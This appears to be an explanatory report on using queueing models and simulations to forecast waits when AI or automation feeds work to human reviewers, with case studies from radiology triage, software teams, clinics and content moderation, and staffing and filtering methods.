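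Busy queues need much longer simulation runs. To get within 5% of the true average wait, the simulation needs about 80,000 claims at a utilisation (ρ) of two-thirds, but about 3.7 million at 0.96. *Queueing Simulation in Heavy Traffic* finds that the required run length grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², and that estimates tend to be too low when the queue is close to saturation. *Planning Queueing Simulations* gives simple formulas for estimating the run length in advance.

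If a stage is overloaded, its average wait keeps growing for as long as the simulation runs. In one of Alenezi's scenarios, AI wrote all the code and the reviewers were busy practically all the time. The average wait for review rose from 2.8 hours to 72, and 6.6% of the changes written during the simulated year were still unfinished at the end. A longer run would have given a longer wait, so the 72-hour figure depends as much on the length of the run as on the team.

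### Running both designs on the same arrivals

An office usually cares less about the exact wait than about the difference between the old design and the new one. If each design gets its own random arrivals, an unusually busy run for one of them can hide or exaggerate the effect of the automation. It is better to give both designs the same claims, arriving at the same times and needing the same amount of review. Statisticians call this method *common random numbers*. The variance of the difference between averages A and B is

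Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. If each average has a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes from run to run, the difference between independent runs has one of 2.1. With shared claims and a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.67, and the office needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

The claims stay matched only if each stage has its own sequence of random numbers. With one shared sequence, a single extra draw for a machine error would shift every later number, and the two designs would no longer be processing the same claims. Alenezi used separate sequences, and so could test the model by switching off every effect of AI-written code. Simulated teams that used such code then gave exactly the same results as teams that did not.

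The office can also compare matched claims one by one. If only drafting gets faster and claims stay in order, the recursion for a series of stages implies that no claim can finish later than before, so a later finish in the simulation points to a programming error. To study induced demand, the modeller can add new claims among the original ones and measure how long the originals are delayed.

Alenezi's results show how much can depend on whether developers are assumed to use the time AI saves them to submit more changes. In a simulated team with little spare reviewing capacity, AI wrote three-quarters of the changes. The median time from first saved work to release rose by 10% when developers submitted more changes and fell by 2.5% when the number of changes stayed the same.

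The comparison should include the number of jobs finished as well as the wait. One of Lim and colleagues' simulated schedules cut the average wait by 41%, but the doctor saw 33 patients in the session instead of 39.

### Which figure needs the most careful measurement

Running the model more times does not correct a wrong input. The next table shows how the wait for review depends on the average review time when claims arrive at random, averaging 5 an hour, and review times are exponentially distributed. The last column shows how much longer the wait is if reviews take 1% longer than the office thought.

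| Average review (minutes) | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) | Increase if reviews take 1% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 16 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 27 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 50 | 7% |
| 11 | 0.92 | 121 | 15% |
| 11.5 | 0.96 | about 265 | 32% |

At 12 minutes the queue grows without limit. The queue in the last row would take on the order of 430 working hours to approach its long-run average, so an office in that position would see it lengthen for months.

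Other inputs affect the wait less. With 10-minute reviews, 1% more claims would lengthen the wait by about 6%, and a 1% rise in the c² of review times would lengthen it by only 0.5%. In the case that Burke's theorem covers, the speed of the drafting software has no effect on the wait.

The average human time per claim, including repairs as well as reviews, therefore deserves the most careful measurement. Suppose reviews average 8 minutes and 5% of claims later need an hour of repair. The repairs add 3 minutes per claim, raising the average to 11 minutes. An office that had timed only the reviews would forecast a wait of 16 minutes. If the repairs come back at random times and join the same queue, the actual wait would be about 154 minutes.

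A small pilot can't measure the average review time precisely enough to forecast waits in a busy office. If 100 timed reviews average 10 minutes and vary as much as an exponential distribution, the margin of error is about 2 minutes either way. At the low end of that range, the forecast wait is 16 minutes, and at the high end the queue never stops growing. With 1,500 timed reviews, the margin shrinks to half a minute and the forecast wait is between 36 and 74 minutes. Fewer timings are enough if review times vary less.

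The escape rate is just as hard to estimate. If a recheck of 200 approved claims finds errors in 5%, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. With 8-minute reviews and hour-long repairs, human time would average between 9.2 and 12.8 minutes per claim, so the office could not be sure that its reviewer would keep up.

A forecast should come with a range that reflects the uncertainty of its inputs. Alenezi had no direct measurements of how AI affects the process, so he ran the model with 600 combinations of assumptions and counted how often each result held. In about 97% of the combinations, AI-written code raised the share of releases that failed, both for teams with strong engineering practices and for teams with weak ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of figures, but this doesn't mean it has a 97% chance of being true.

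### A hospital model from measured times

*Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes an early model of this kind that used mostly measured inputs. The researchers built it for a university hospital in Hamburg to estimate how much sooner radiologists would report urgent chest X-rays if AI sorted the worklist.

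In the simulation, an X-ray machine produces images at a rate that varies through the day, and each image shows up to eight kinds of finding. The AI detects some findings, misses others and raises some false alarms. The program then places the image in the worklist according to its most urgent detected finding, and a simulated radiologist works down the list.

The researchers took the times between X-rays, and between finished reports, from 1,408 examinations over two separate weeks. A radiologist labelled 600 X-rays to show how common each finding was. A collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, appeared in 3.8% of them. The AI's error rates came from tests on labelled images, not from a trial in the department. The researchers assumed that sorting the worklist would not change the radiologist's pace, and that the radiologist cleared it once every 24 hours.

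With X-rays read in order of arrival, the simulated average time to a finished report was 80.1 minutes, compared with the hospital's real average of 80. AI sorting cut the average for collapsed lungs to 35.6 minutes and raised it for normal X-rays to 113.9. But the longest time for a collapsed lung rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the AI missed some cases and sent them to the end of the list. Moving any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait cut the longest time for a collapsed lung to 979 minutes and raised the average to 38.5.

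The match with the real average is only limited evidence that the model is right. The reporting times are gaps between finished reports, so they include pauses, phone calls and any time when the list was empty. Over two weeks, a department finishes about as many reports as it takes X-rays, so the average gap between reports is nearly the same as the average gap between X-rays. A simulated radiologist who works at that pace is busy almost all the time, and the worklist would keep growing if the model did not empty it every day. The simulated wait therefore depends partly on this daily clearing, which the researchers assumed and did not measure.

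The longest times also need caution because they come from 11,000 simulated days, and the longest recorded wait tends to rise as a simulation continues. They are useful for comparing the designs, which were all simulated for the same number of days, but not for predicting the worst wait in a normal year.

### A model of developers and AI agents

Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, relied much more on other people's data. He used a simulation to find the cheapest mix of human developers and AI agents in 432 scenarios with different assumptions about the project, the developers and the agents.

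The model runs in one-week steps and does not track individual jobs. New features arrive at random each week. A full-time developer has 40 hours, which go first to talking with colleagues, then to monitoring agents, reviewing design proposals and resolving cases that agents have escalated. Any remaining time goes to writing features and fixing bugs. The agents also write features and introduce bugs. Tests and reviews catch some of these bugs before the next release.

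If 20 or more escalations are waiting for a human, the agents work 6% to 40% more slowly, depending on the scenario, and make more errors. A mid-level developer needs 2 hours per escalation and could resolve at most 20 a week.

The table compares where the two models got their main inputs.

| Input | X-ray worklist | Developers and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Measured in the department | Measured in 1,000 public software projects; the highest rate is assumed |
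| Human time per job | Measured from gaps between reports | Borrowed from estimates for standard coding tasks |
| Accuracy of the automation | From tests on labelled images | Borrowed mostly from published AI benchmarks |
| Share of work escalated | None in the model | Borrowed from records of coding sessions: 1% to 3% |
| Human time spent on the automation | Assumed to be none | Assumed: 2.5 hours a week per monitored agent, 1 to 4 hours per escalation |
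| Starting point | Empty worklist every 24 hours | New project with no backlog |

Because the model moves in weekly steps, it can't show how long work waits within a week. Herbold reports costs instead, including the cost of bugs that reach users. He ran the final candidates 1,000 times each over two simulated years, which gave typical costs a margin of about 2%. The assumptions about agents affect the results far more than that margin does. Teams with agents were cheaper than human-only teams in 98.8% of scenarios with the most capable agents, but in only 44.4% with expensive, error-prone ones.

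Herbold varied the agents' abilities and prices widely but kept the basic monitoring time at 2.5 hours per agent in every scenario. In some scenarios, good documentation reduces this time by up to 40%. Without that reduction, monitoring 16 agents would fill a developer's whole week. If each agent needed 5 hours, monitoring 8 would fill the week.

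## How well have such models predicted real waiting times?

Researchers have seldom compared a queueing forecast for an automated process with the waits that followed. The most thorough comparison concerns software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. The forecasts agreed with the waits observed, but these were estimated too imprecisely for the comparison to be a demanding test.

### AI triage for blood clots in the lung

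A *pulmonary embolism* is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and doctors look for one with a chest CT scan. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied a US academic hospital that installed an AI device to flag scans with a likely clot and put them ahead of everything else in the queue. Their model, QuCAD, is the single-device version of the one Mastrianni and colleagues used for strokes.

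The study covers 11,252 chest scans from January 2018 to April 2022, of which 1,683 showed a clot. For those 1,683, the researchers measured turnaround time, from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report. They compared the 23 months before the device with the 29 months after, and separated working hours (8 am to 5 pm on weekdays) from nights, weekends and holidays.

The radiologists who read these scans also read many other images, so the model needed data on the whole queue. The hospital's image archive supplied 527,234 records of who closed a case and when. For each day, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the gaps between arriving exams. The curve fit very closely, as expected if exams arrive at random. The average gap was 2.17 minutes during working hours and 3.19 minutes outside them.

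The archive did not record when a radiologist opened a case, so the researchers estimated reading times from the gap between one closed case and the next. They used only cases read by residents (doctors still training as radiologists), who usually read one case right after another. They excluded gaps of more than an hour and days with fewer than 30 cases. Chest scans with a clot took an average of 12.1 minutes to read, chest scans without one took 11.4, and all other exams took 6.1.

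In its maker's tests, the device detected 90.6% of clots and wrongly flagged about 10% of the chest scans without one. It doesn't check the other exams in the queue, so only about one exam in 200 moves to the front, and the rest wait barely longer. The table shows the results in minutes, alongside the forecasts for a team of three radiologists.

| | Working hours | Off-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average turnaround before the device | 68.9 | 44.8 |
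| Average turnaround with the device | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Forecast saving (95% range of simulations) | 29.6 (23.2 to 38.1) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |

Both forecasts lie well inside the observed intervals. The off-hours saving was not statistically significant, as one would expect if the true saving was about 2 minutes.

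### Why the device helped mainly in working hours

A device that reorders a queue can save a patient at most the time they would otherwise have spent waiting in it. The paper does not report how long patients waited in its model, so the next table estimates those waits by applying the Erlang C formula to the same inputs, with an average reading time of 6.17 minutes across all exams.

| Period | Radiologists | Utilisation | Average wait without the device (minutes) |
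|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 3 | 95% | 35 |
| Working hours | 4 | 71% | 2.4 |
| Off-hours | 3 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Off-hours | 2 | 97% | 89 |

Exams arrive about one and a half times as often in working hours as off-hours, but with three radiologists the wait is about fifteen times as long. The device catches 90.6% of clots, so even if every flagged scan skipped the wait entirely, the average saving would be at most 32 minutes in working hours and 2.2 minutes off-hours. QuCAD's forecasts of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes are just below those limits.

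Adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would cut the wait for every patient from 35 minutes to 2.4. The device saves nearly as much time, but only for patients with a clot, who account for about one exam in 300. With four radiologists, the device would save almost no time, and Thompson and colleagues found the same in their simulations. They also found that it would save nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist off-hours and slightly slower arrivals.

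This sensitivity to staffing could explain why hospitals report different results. The researchers cite one hospital where a similar device saved a statistically significant 12 minutes, and two others where the savings of 7 and 8 minutes could have been due to chance. They did not run the model with those hospitals' workloads, so the explanation is untested.

### How demanding was the test?

The observed intervals are so wide that much worse forecasts would also have fallen inside them, such as a saving of 15 minutes in both periods. The data also don't firmly establish that the device saved more time in working hours, because the two observed savings differ by 19 minutes, with a margin of error of about 21.

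A few very slow reports also strongly affect these averages. During working hours, the median turnaround fell from 35.4 to 22.4 minutes, while the time that only the slowest 2.5% of reports exceeded fell from 425 to 199 minutes.

The forecast depends on how many radiologists were on site, which nobody measured. Radiologists at the hospital told the researchers that three or four of them were usually there to read these scans. The researchers ran the model with two to five radiologists and reported the forecast for three. With four, the model predicted a saving of about 2 minutes during working hours, which is outside the observed interval, and two radiologists could not have kept up with the work. The researchers did all these calculations after the device had been in use, so the outcome was available when they chose which forecast to report.

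As in the Hamburg X-ray model, the gaps between closed cases can include idle time. If three radiologists kept up with the work, the gaps would average 6.5 minutes in working hours however fast they read, and the estimated reading time is close to that, at 6.17 minutes. Counting only busy residents should remove much of the idle time, but even a little left over could greatly change the average wait. If reading took 5.5 minutes, the average wait would be under 9 minutes instead of 35.

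The estimated arrival rates also don't match the number of records. Over the whole study period, the 527,234 records average one every 4.3 minutes, longer than both estimated gaps between arrivals. A curve fitted to many short gaps may miss a few long quiet spells, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

Even if the average gap is right, the forecast for an average day differs from the average of the daily forecasts. The daily average gap in working hours mostly fell between 1.59 and 2.72 minutes. Three radiologists would be overloaded at gaps below about 2.06 minutes, but at 2.72 minutes the long-run wait would be only 5 minutes. The hospital may have assigned more people on busy days, but the archive can't show whether it did.

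Another problem is that, at 95% utilisation, the queue would take roughly 49 hours to settle near its long-run average, but the working day lasts only nine. Each simulation ran for 100,000 patients, or about 3,600 hours at the working-hours rate, without a quiet night to clear the backlog. A real queue that starts each morning fairly short would usually have a shorter average wait than the simulated one.

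Thompson and colleagues compared only the time saved, and the model predicts total turnaround less well. Adding the 12 minutes of reading to the calculated wait gives a turnaround of about 47 minutes in working hours and 14 off-hours, but the hospital's averages before the device were 69 and 45. Other delays must account for the difference, such as time before a scan reaches the queue or time that radiologists spend away from it. If the device doesn't affect those delays, they cancel out of the saving, so a model can predict the saving correctly and still be unreliable for predicting how long patients will wait.

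The researchers also discarded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records showed the report finished before the scan did. Staff entered each scan's finishing time by hand, sometimes late. The researchers argue that this hardly affects the comparison because they treated both periods the same way. But a quick report is more likely than a slow one to be finished before a late entry is made. If the device made reports quicker, more of the quickest ones would have been discarded, and the observed time saving would be too small.

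The study had no comparison hospital, and most of the period with the device fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed hospitals' workloads. The off-hours results slightly reduce this concern, because a change that sped up all reporting should have shown up at night too.

The study is fair evidence that QuCAD can distinguish hospitals where triage will save a lot of time from those where it will save hardly any, but weak evidence that it can predict how many minutes triage will save. In a stricter test, researchers would publish the forecast before the device arrived, record how many radiologists were working each hour, and log when they opened each case.

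### A forecast for same-day breast imaging

Some models predict that a new process will lengthen waits. In *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Design and Assess an AI-aided Workflow*, Lin, Hoyt and colleagues (2024) simulated a breast imaging centre in Los Angeles that sends women home after a screening mammogram and calls some back another day for further tests. In the proposed process, AI reads each mammogram immediately. If it finds something suspicious and a radiologist agrees, the woman has further tests the same day.

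The simulated centre is open nine hours a day and receives about six patients an hour. It has three mammography machines and two ultrasound machines. Over 500 simulated days, the new process raised average waits for most examinations by 13–31% and cut the number of patients who finished their visit by 4%, from 47.7 a day to 45.8. The wait for an ultrasound after a mammogram rose the most, but only from about 10 minutes to 13.

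The researchers simulated the AI reading and the same-day tests only in combination, but their inputs allow a rough separation of the two effects. The AI reading doesn't occupy a scanner, so it can't by itself make anyone wait longer for one. About 12% of screened women would need same-day tests, and most of those would need an ultrasound, which would raise the utilisation of the ultrasound machines from about 70% to 78%. The longer waits for scanners, and probably the drop in patient numbers, therefore come from the same-day policy.

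The AI reading mainly affects how long women stay. Screening visits became 16 minutes longer on average, and 15 of those minutes come from the reading stage. In a related analysis, the researchers split the 15 minutes into 3 for the AI and 12 for a radiologist. Women with a normal result are supposed to leave without waiting for a radiologist, but the simulation seems to have kept them for the full 15 minutes. If so, it overstates the AI's effect on most visits by about 12 minutes.

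The simulation also shows that shortening the wait at one stage can lengthen it at the next. Adding a fourth mammography machine to the new process cut the wait for mammography from about 5 minutes to about 1, but patients then reached ultrasound sooner, and the wait there rose from about 13 minutes to about 14. A third ultrasound machine cut that wait to between 1 and 2 minutes and brought the number of patients almost back to its old level.

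Lin and colleagues point out that the loss of patients may be temporary. The same-day tests replace appointments that the women would have had later, but the model kept the usual number of those appointments in the schedule. On the other hand, it assumed that radiologists never cause delays, although the new process would interrupt them throughout the day.

Nobody appears to have checked the forecast against a real clinic. The researchers planned to compare it with data from a pilot but reported no results. They had checked their model of the existing process only against the number of patients per day, which it matched. The model also produced a 10-minute wait for a dressing room, but the researchers had seen no such wait when they visited the centre.

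### Forecasts of changes that did not involve automation

Hospitals have used simulation for decades, but there is no long record comparing forecasts with outcomes. Mohiuddin, Busby and colleagues (2017), in *Patient flow within UK emergency departments*, found 21 simulation studies, of which three reported what happened when a hospital made the change. In one of the three, the outcome closely matched the forecast. *A systematic review of simulation methods applied to cancer care services* covers 51 papers, none of which mentioned anyone putting its findings into practice. Brailsford (2022), in *Closing the Implementation Gap*, also sees remarkably little evidence of successful implementation after some 70 years of such models. Published comparisons may show more accurate forecasts than is typical, since researchers have little reason to publicize a forecast that failed.

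One of the clearest comparisons between forecast and real times comes from a Munich eye clinic. In *Big data simulations for capacity improvement in a general ophthalmology clinic*, Kern, König and colleagues (2021) adjusted a simulation by hand until it matched the clinic's records. Simulated visits averaged 225 minutes, and real visits averaged 229. They then simulated nine other schedules and staffing levels. Among the schedules that needed no extra staff, the clinic adopted the one with the shortest forecast visit, which was 153 minutes. Real visits under the new schedule averaged 183 minutes.

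The clinic saved 46 minutes per visit, just under two-thirds of the 72 that the simulation predicted. The researchers ran enough simulations to keep random error within about 15 minutes, so that error can't explain the 26-minute shortfall. One possible cause is that the model matched the total time under the old schedule but not its parts. Patients actually waited 101 minutes before first seeing a doctor, compared with 85 in the simulation. Choosing the schedule with the best simulated result also favours schedules whose savings the model happens to overestimate.

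*Healthcare Engineering* describes an emergency room where results also fell short of the forecast. The simulation predicted an average stay of 33 minutes after a set of process changes, but the average measured over a week after the changes was 46 minutes. Both forecasts were too optimistic, though two cases can't establish a general bias.

A merger of HIV and general outpatient services at a clinic in Zambia suggests that such errors come from the model's inputs. *Modeling the Impact of Integrating HIV and Outpatient Health Services* reports that simulations that used pre-merger conditions, and left out a new HIV-testing step, implied shorter times for both groups. Average times actually rose from 93 to 127 minutes for HIV patients and from 84 to 111 for the others, though the testing step and extra registration added only about 4 minutes of work per general outpatient. A simulation of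 the clinic as it ran after the merger gave 128 and 117 minutes. The model could reproduce the queue when it had the right inputs, but some of them did not exist until the clinic had changed.

### Automation in other sectors

One randomised trial tested a prediction from queueing theory about automation, but the prediction concerned output rather than waiting times. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which took place at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had far more patients than its three specialists could see. On 51 randomly chosen days, AI examined eligible patients with diabetes, and those with no sign of eye disease were sent home. On 54 other days, all patients saw a specialist.

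In the researchers' model of an overloaded clinic, each patient the AI sends home frees a place for someone else. Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose 40%, from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist-hour. The paper's counts imply that specialists saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour in both groups, so nearly all the increase came from patients who needed only the AI. This fits the model well, but the researchers had predicted that output would rise but not by how much, and they did not measure waiting times. The lead author also has ties to the company that makes the AI.

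Studies of road tolls come close to testing such a model against real waiting times. *Operational Benefits of Electronic Toll Collection* (1997) measured traffic at toll plazas around Orlando before and after the operator introduced electronic payment, and found that the average queueing delay fell by a minute per vehicle. *New model for evaluation of traffic operations at electronic toll collection plazas* confirmed that a simulation matched existing traffic at the same operator's busiest plaza. It then forecast that total delay would halve at overloaded plazas if only 10% of drivers switched to electronic payment, because waiting times rise steeply when a plaza is near capacity. This forecast would be easy to test, but the before-and-after measurements were made before it was published.

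Other studies measured waits before and after automation without comparing them with a forecast, so they show that automation can shorten waits but not whether the size of the reduction could have been predicted. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Waiting Time for Medical Care* found waits about 12 minutes shorter at a São Paulo hospital that automated patient registration. In *Impact of Total Laboratory Automation on Urine Culture Turnaround Time*, the median time to a result fell from 50 hours to 34.

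A correct forecast for one stage can still mislead a manager who cares about the whole process. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a randomised trial in which AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to the CT scan that follows was 53 days in both groups. QuCAD would not have shown this, because it covers only the wait for a report.

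Some forecasts are hard to check because people act on the queue before it reaches the predicted length. The European Union's new Entry/Exit System records travellers' fingerprints and photographs electronically at the border. The Connexion's *France suspends Dover's EES border checks amid long queues* reports that French officials relaxed some of the checks in May 2026 after queues of several hours at Dover, and that the wait for tourist traffic had fallen to about 35 minutes by the next morning. In July, British MPs warned that freight there could wait up to 12 hours, according to CILT(UK)'s *12-hour long queues predicted at Dover due to EES checks* (2026). If officials relax the checks whenever queues grow, researchers can't use the resulting waits to test a forecast for the full checks. Frontex, the EU's border agency, told Which? for its article *Warning* that it does not collect waiting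 times for travellers from outside the EU.

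## What keeps the downstream queue short?

An office can shorten the review queue by letting in less work, adding reviewers, having people review only some of the drafts, or spending less time on each review. The table compares these changes for a claims office where 7 drafts an hour reach one reviewer, with random arrivals and exponential review times that average 8 minutes.

| Change | Average wait for review (minutes) | Who bears the cost |
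|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | Everyone who waits |
| Turn away one claim in seven | 32 | People whose claims the office refuses |
| Let software approve one draft in seven unread | 32 | People harmed by errors in those drafts |
| Cut the average review to just under 7 minutes | 27 | The same people, if the reviewer saves time by skipping checks |
| Add a second reviewer to the same queue | 2 | The office, which pays another salary |

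Cutting the reviewer's work by one-seventh triples their spare time, from 4 minutes an hour to 12, which removes roughly three-quarters of the wait.

### Holding drafts back

Many software teams use Kanban, a method that limits *work in progress*, the jobs a team has started but not finished. *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025) explains that people pull in a new task when they have room for it. In the claims office, the software might write a new draft only when fewer than five are waiting.

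The review queue could then never exceed five claims, but that alone would save no time. Claims would still arrive at the same rate and the reviewer would work no faster, so any others would wait to be drafted instead of waiting for review.

The limit can still prevent wasted work. If the reviewer discovers that the software misreads a form, the office has to redo five drafts instead of fifty. Drafts can also go out of date while they wait. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post from February 2026, describes software projects with so many proposed changes waiting that many can no longer be merged by the time someone looks at them.

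A very strict limit makes the wait longer. Suppose 6 claims arrive each hour and the software, which takes a minute per draft, starts only when the reviewer is free. The reviewer then loses a minute on every claim, which raises the reviewer's effective utilisation from 0.8 to 0.9. The average time a claim spends in the office doubles from 41 minutes to about 82. Keeping just one finished draft ready avoids nearly all of this loss.

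Limits also cause *blocking*. When the space between two stages is full, a drafter who finishes a draft has nowhere to put it and can't start the next. The table shows the maximum number of claims the office can finish per hour when there is always another claim to draft. Drafting and review times are exponentially distributed, and reviews average 8 minutes.

| Drafts that can wait for review | Person drafting in 9 minutes | Software drafting in 1 minute |
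|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| No limit | 6.7 | 7.5 |

Tight limits on the number of drafts waiting for review are much safer after an automated stage than after a human one. With a human drafter and no waiting space, a slow review stops the drafter and a slow draft leaves the reviewer idle. An office that receives 6 claims an hour needs room for at least four waiting drafts to keep up. With fast software, the reviewer almost never runs out of drafts. The software is blocked most of the time, but idle software costs little.

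### When fewer open jobs means faster work

A limit on jobs in progress can shorten the average time to finish a job, not just move the queue, if people have been working on too many at once. Suppose a judge has two cases that need two hearings each. If the judge finishes one before starting the other, the cases end after two and four hearings, an average of three. If the judge alternates between them, the first case ends after three hearings instead of two, and the average rises to 3.5. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015), in *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, found that among Italian judges with equal workloads, those who worked on more trials at once took longer to finish them.

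Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, tested a remedy at a labour appeals court in Rome. Most cases there needed two or three hearings, and judges booked each hearing only after the previous one, so a case went to the back of the calendar every time. It usually came up again about nine months later, after the judge had seen more than 500 other cases and forgotten much of it.

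Six judges began estimating how many hearings each new case would need and booking them all at the start, about six weeks apart. Bray and colleagues compared them with 44 other judges over the five years before the change and the three years after. Relative to the others, the six completed 11% more cases a day, and their cases took 111 fewer days (12%). By the end they had 87 fewer cases pending, and parties appealed their decisions 3.8% less often.

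This is unusually direct evidence that limiting open work can raise output, though it comes from only six judges, who had already been persuaded of the idea. The result also depends on how the chance of finishing a case changes with each hearing. At this court, it rose from 29% at the first hearing to 50% at the fourth, so it was better to finish cases that were already open. If a failed attempt is instead a sign that a case is unusually hard, then under the same model it is better to move on to new cases.

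The judges still kept about six weeks' worth of cases open, because lawyers needed that long between hearings. Similarly, a reviewer who often waits for answers needs enough open drafts to work on in the meantime.

### Limiting what people submit

An office can also refuse work before it enters any queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes giving each verified submitter an allowance of submissions that go straight to review. Further submissions take a more costly route. The allowance has to reflect how long submissions take to review, not just how many there are. The costly route also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many people use it.

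*The Final Bottleneck* describes a blunter method used by Pi, a software project that automatically closes proposed changes from people who aren't already trusted. This protects reviewers' time but also shuts out good work by newcomers.

A refusal reduces the reviewers' work only if the person doesn't come back. If the office turns away a quarter of all attempts but everyone keeps trying until they succeed, as many claims reach the reviewers in the long run as if no one had been turned away. Janssen and van Leeuwaarden (2013), in *Staffing many-server systems with admission control and retrials*, work out staffing for services where people who are turned away try again.

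### How many reviewers to add

When reviewers share one queue, a larger team needs proportionally less spare capacity. The *square-root staffing rule* turns this into a number of people:

staff = R + β√R

R is the workload measured in full-time workers, which equals the number of jobs per hour multiplied by the hours each job takes. β is a number the manager chooses, and a higher β shortens waits.

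The square root comes from random variation. Assuming random arrivals and exponential review times, if a free reviewer were always available, the number of reviews in progress would average R, with a standard deviation of √R. The rule sets the number of reviewers β standard deviations above that average.

Suppose reviews average an hour, and the number arriving rises from 10 an hour to 31. The number of changes at the software company with the doubling target grew by about the same factor. With β at 1, the rule gives 10 + 3.2, or about 13 reviewers, before the rise and 31 + 5.6, or about 37, after it. The table uses the Erlang C formula to compare 37 reviewers with two other staffing levels.

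| Workload R | Reviewers | How the number was chosen | Chance of waiting | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | Square-root rule | 29% | 5.7 |
| 31 | 34 | Three more than R, as before | 50% | 9.9 |
| 31 | 37 | Square-root rule | 22% | 2.2 |
| 31 | 40 | About 30% more than R, as before | 8% | 0.6 |

van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare the same three approaches. As the workload grows, a fixed number of spare workers leaves most jobs waiting, while a fixed percentage leaves more and more people idle. The square-root rule keeps the chance of waiting roughly steady. At a β of 1, it settles at about 22%.

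The rule assumes that any reviewer can take any job. If the office divides the work equally among four specialist teams, each team has an R of 7.75 and needs its own margin, which raises the total from 37 people to about 42.

A large team is also more vulnerable to a forecast that is too low. Thirteen reviewers with a forecast workload of 10 can keep up as long as the actual workload is less than 30% above the forecast. For 37 reviewers with a forecast of 31, the limit is 19%. This matters after automation because induced demand is hard to predict. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) adapts the rule for demand that is more volatile than expected. R should also include repairs and second reviews, just as the nurses' workload in *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* includes returning patients.

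### Setting a filter by its effect on the queue

If people can't review everything, the office has to choose what they see. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this choice for a social media platform. Software scores every post for how toxic it seems. Posts below a certain score stay up without review, and the rest go at random to human reviewers, who each have a separate queue.

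In one numerical example, 10,000 toxic and 40,000 safe posts arrive per unit of time, and one reviewer can handle either 50 toxic or 200 safe posts in that time. Without a filter, the platform would need 400 reviewers. A filter that removed half of the safe posts and 2% of the toxic ones from the review queue would reduce that to 296, but 200 toxic posts per unit of time would stay up unread.

A common approach is to require, say, that 95% of the posts the filter removes are safe, and then to remove as many as possible. This ignores what the remaining posts do to the reviewers. Lee and colleagues instead choose the filter level with the lowest total of four costs:

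total cost = filtering + hiring + wrong classifications + delay

The filter level determines the number of reviewers. Simulating a random path that approximates the work waiting in a very busy queue gives an estimate of the cost of delay and is quicker than simulating every post.

In their experiments, the common approach cost roughly 10% to 150% more, depending on the accuracy required. The size of this gap calls for caution. They used invented data, and they scored both approaches with the formula that their own method minimises, so the common approach could at best have tied.

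Their tests with real online comments support a more modest claim, that a classifier's overall accuracy does not fully determine the cost of delay. They trained 500 versions of a classifier, the software that labels comments as toxic or safe. Among versions with an overall accuracy of 80% to 85%, the estimated cost of delay varied by up to 15–20%. Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors delay urgent comments more than others do.

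Lee and colleagues used real comments but assumed the arrivals, review times and costs, and they did not try the method on a working platform. Their model also has just enough reviewers for the work, so the reviewers are busy practically all the time. It can't show whether a few more people, or a shared queue, would reduce delay more cheaply than a stricter filter.

### Escalation thresholds that move with the queue

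A fixed filter sends people the same share of cases on a quiet morning as in a crisis. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev model a threshold that changes with the number of cases waiting and with the reliability of the AI. Each case has a risk score between 0 and 1. The software passes a case to a person when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ review fee + cost of the delay that one more case causes

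In the example, the expected cost of an error is 50 times the squared risk score when the AI works normally, and twice that when the AI has become less reliable. The review fee is 2. The table applies the rule with no delay cost and with an illustrative delay cost of 6.

| Cost of delay | Threshold, AI normal | Cases sent to people | Threshold, AI less reliable | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
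| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |

Ten cases arrive each minute, and five people can each handle 1.2 a minute. (The paper gives their total capacity as 7.5, but five times 1.2 is 6.) If the rule ignored delay, people would receive 6.6 cases a minute, more than the 6 they can handle.

Wang and Rachev show that the best threshold rises as the queue grows. It falls as the AI becomes less reliable, provided the extra risk of errors outweighs the extra congestion. Changing the threshold can't keep the queue short if the team is too small for the required checks. If the organisation requires a person to check every case with a risk above 0.2, those cases alone exceed the team's capacity, and the queue grows without limit.

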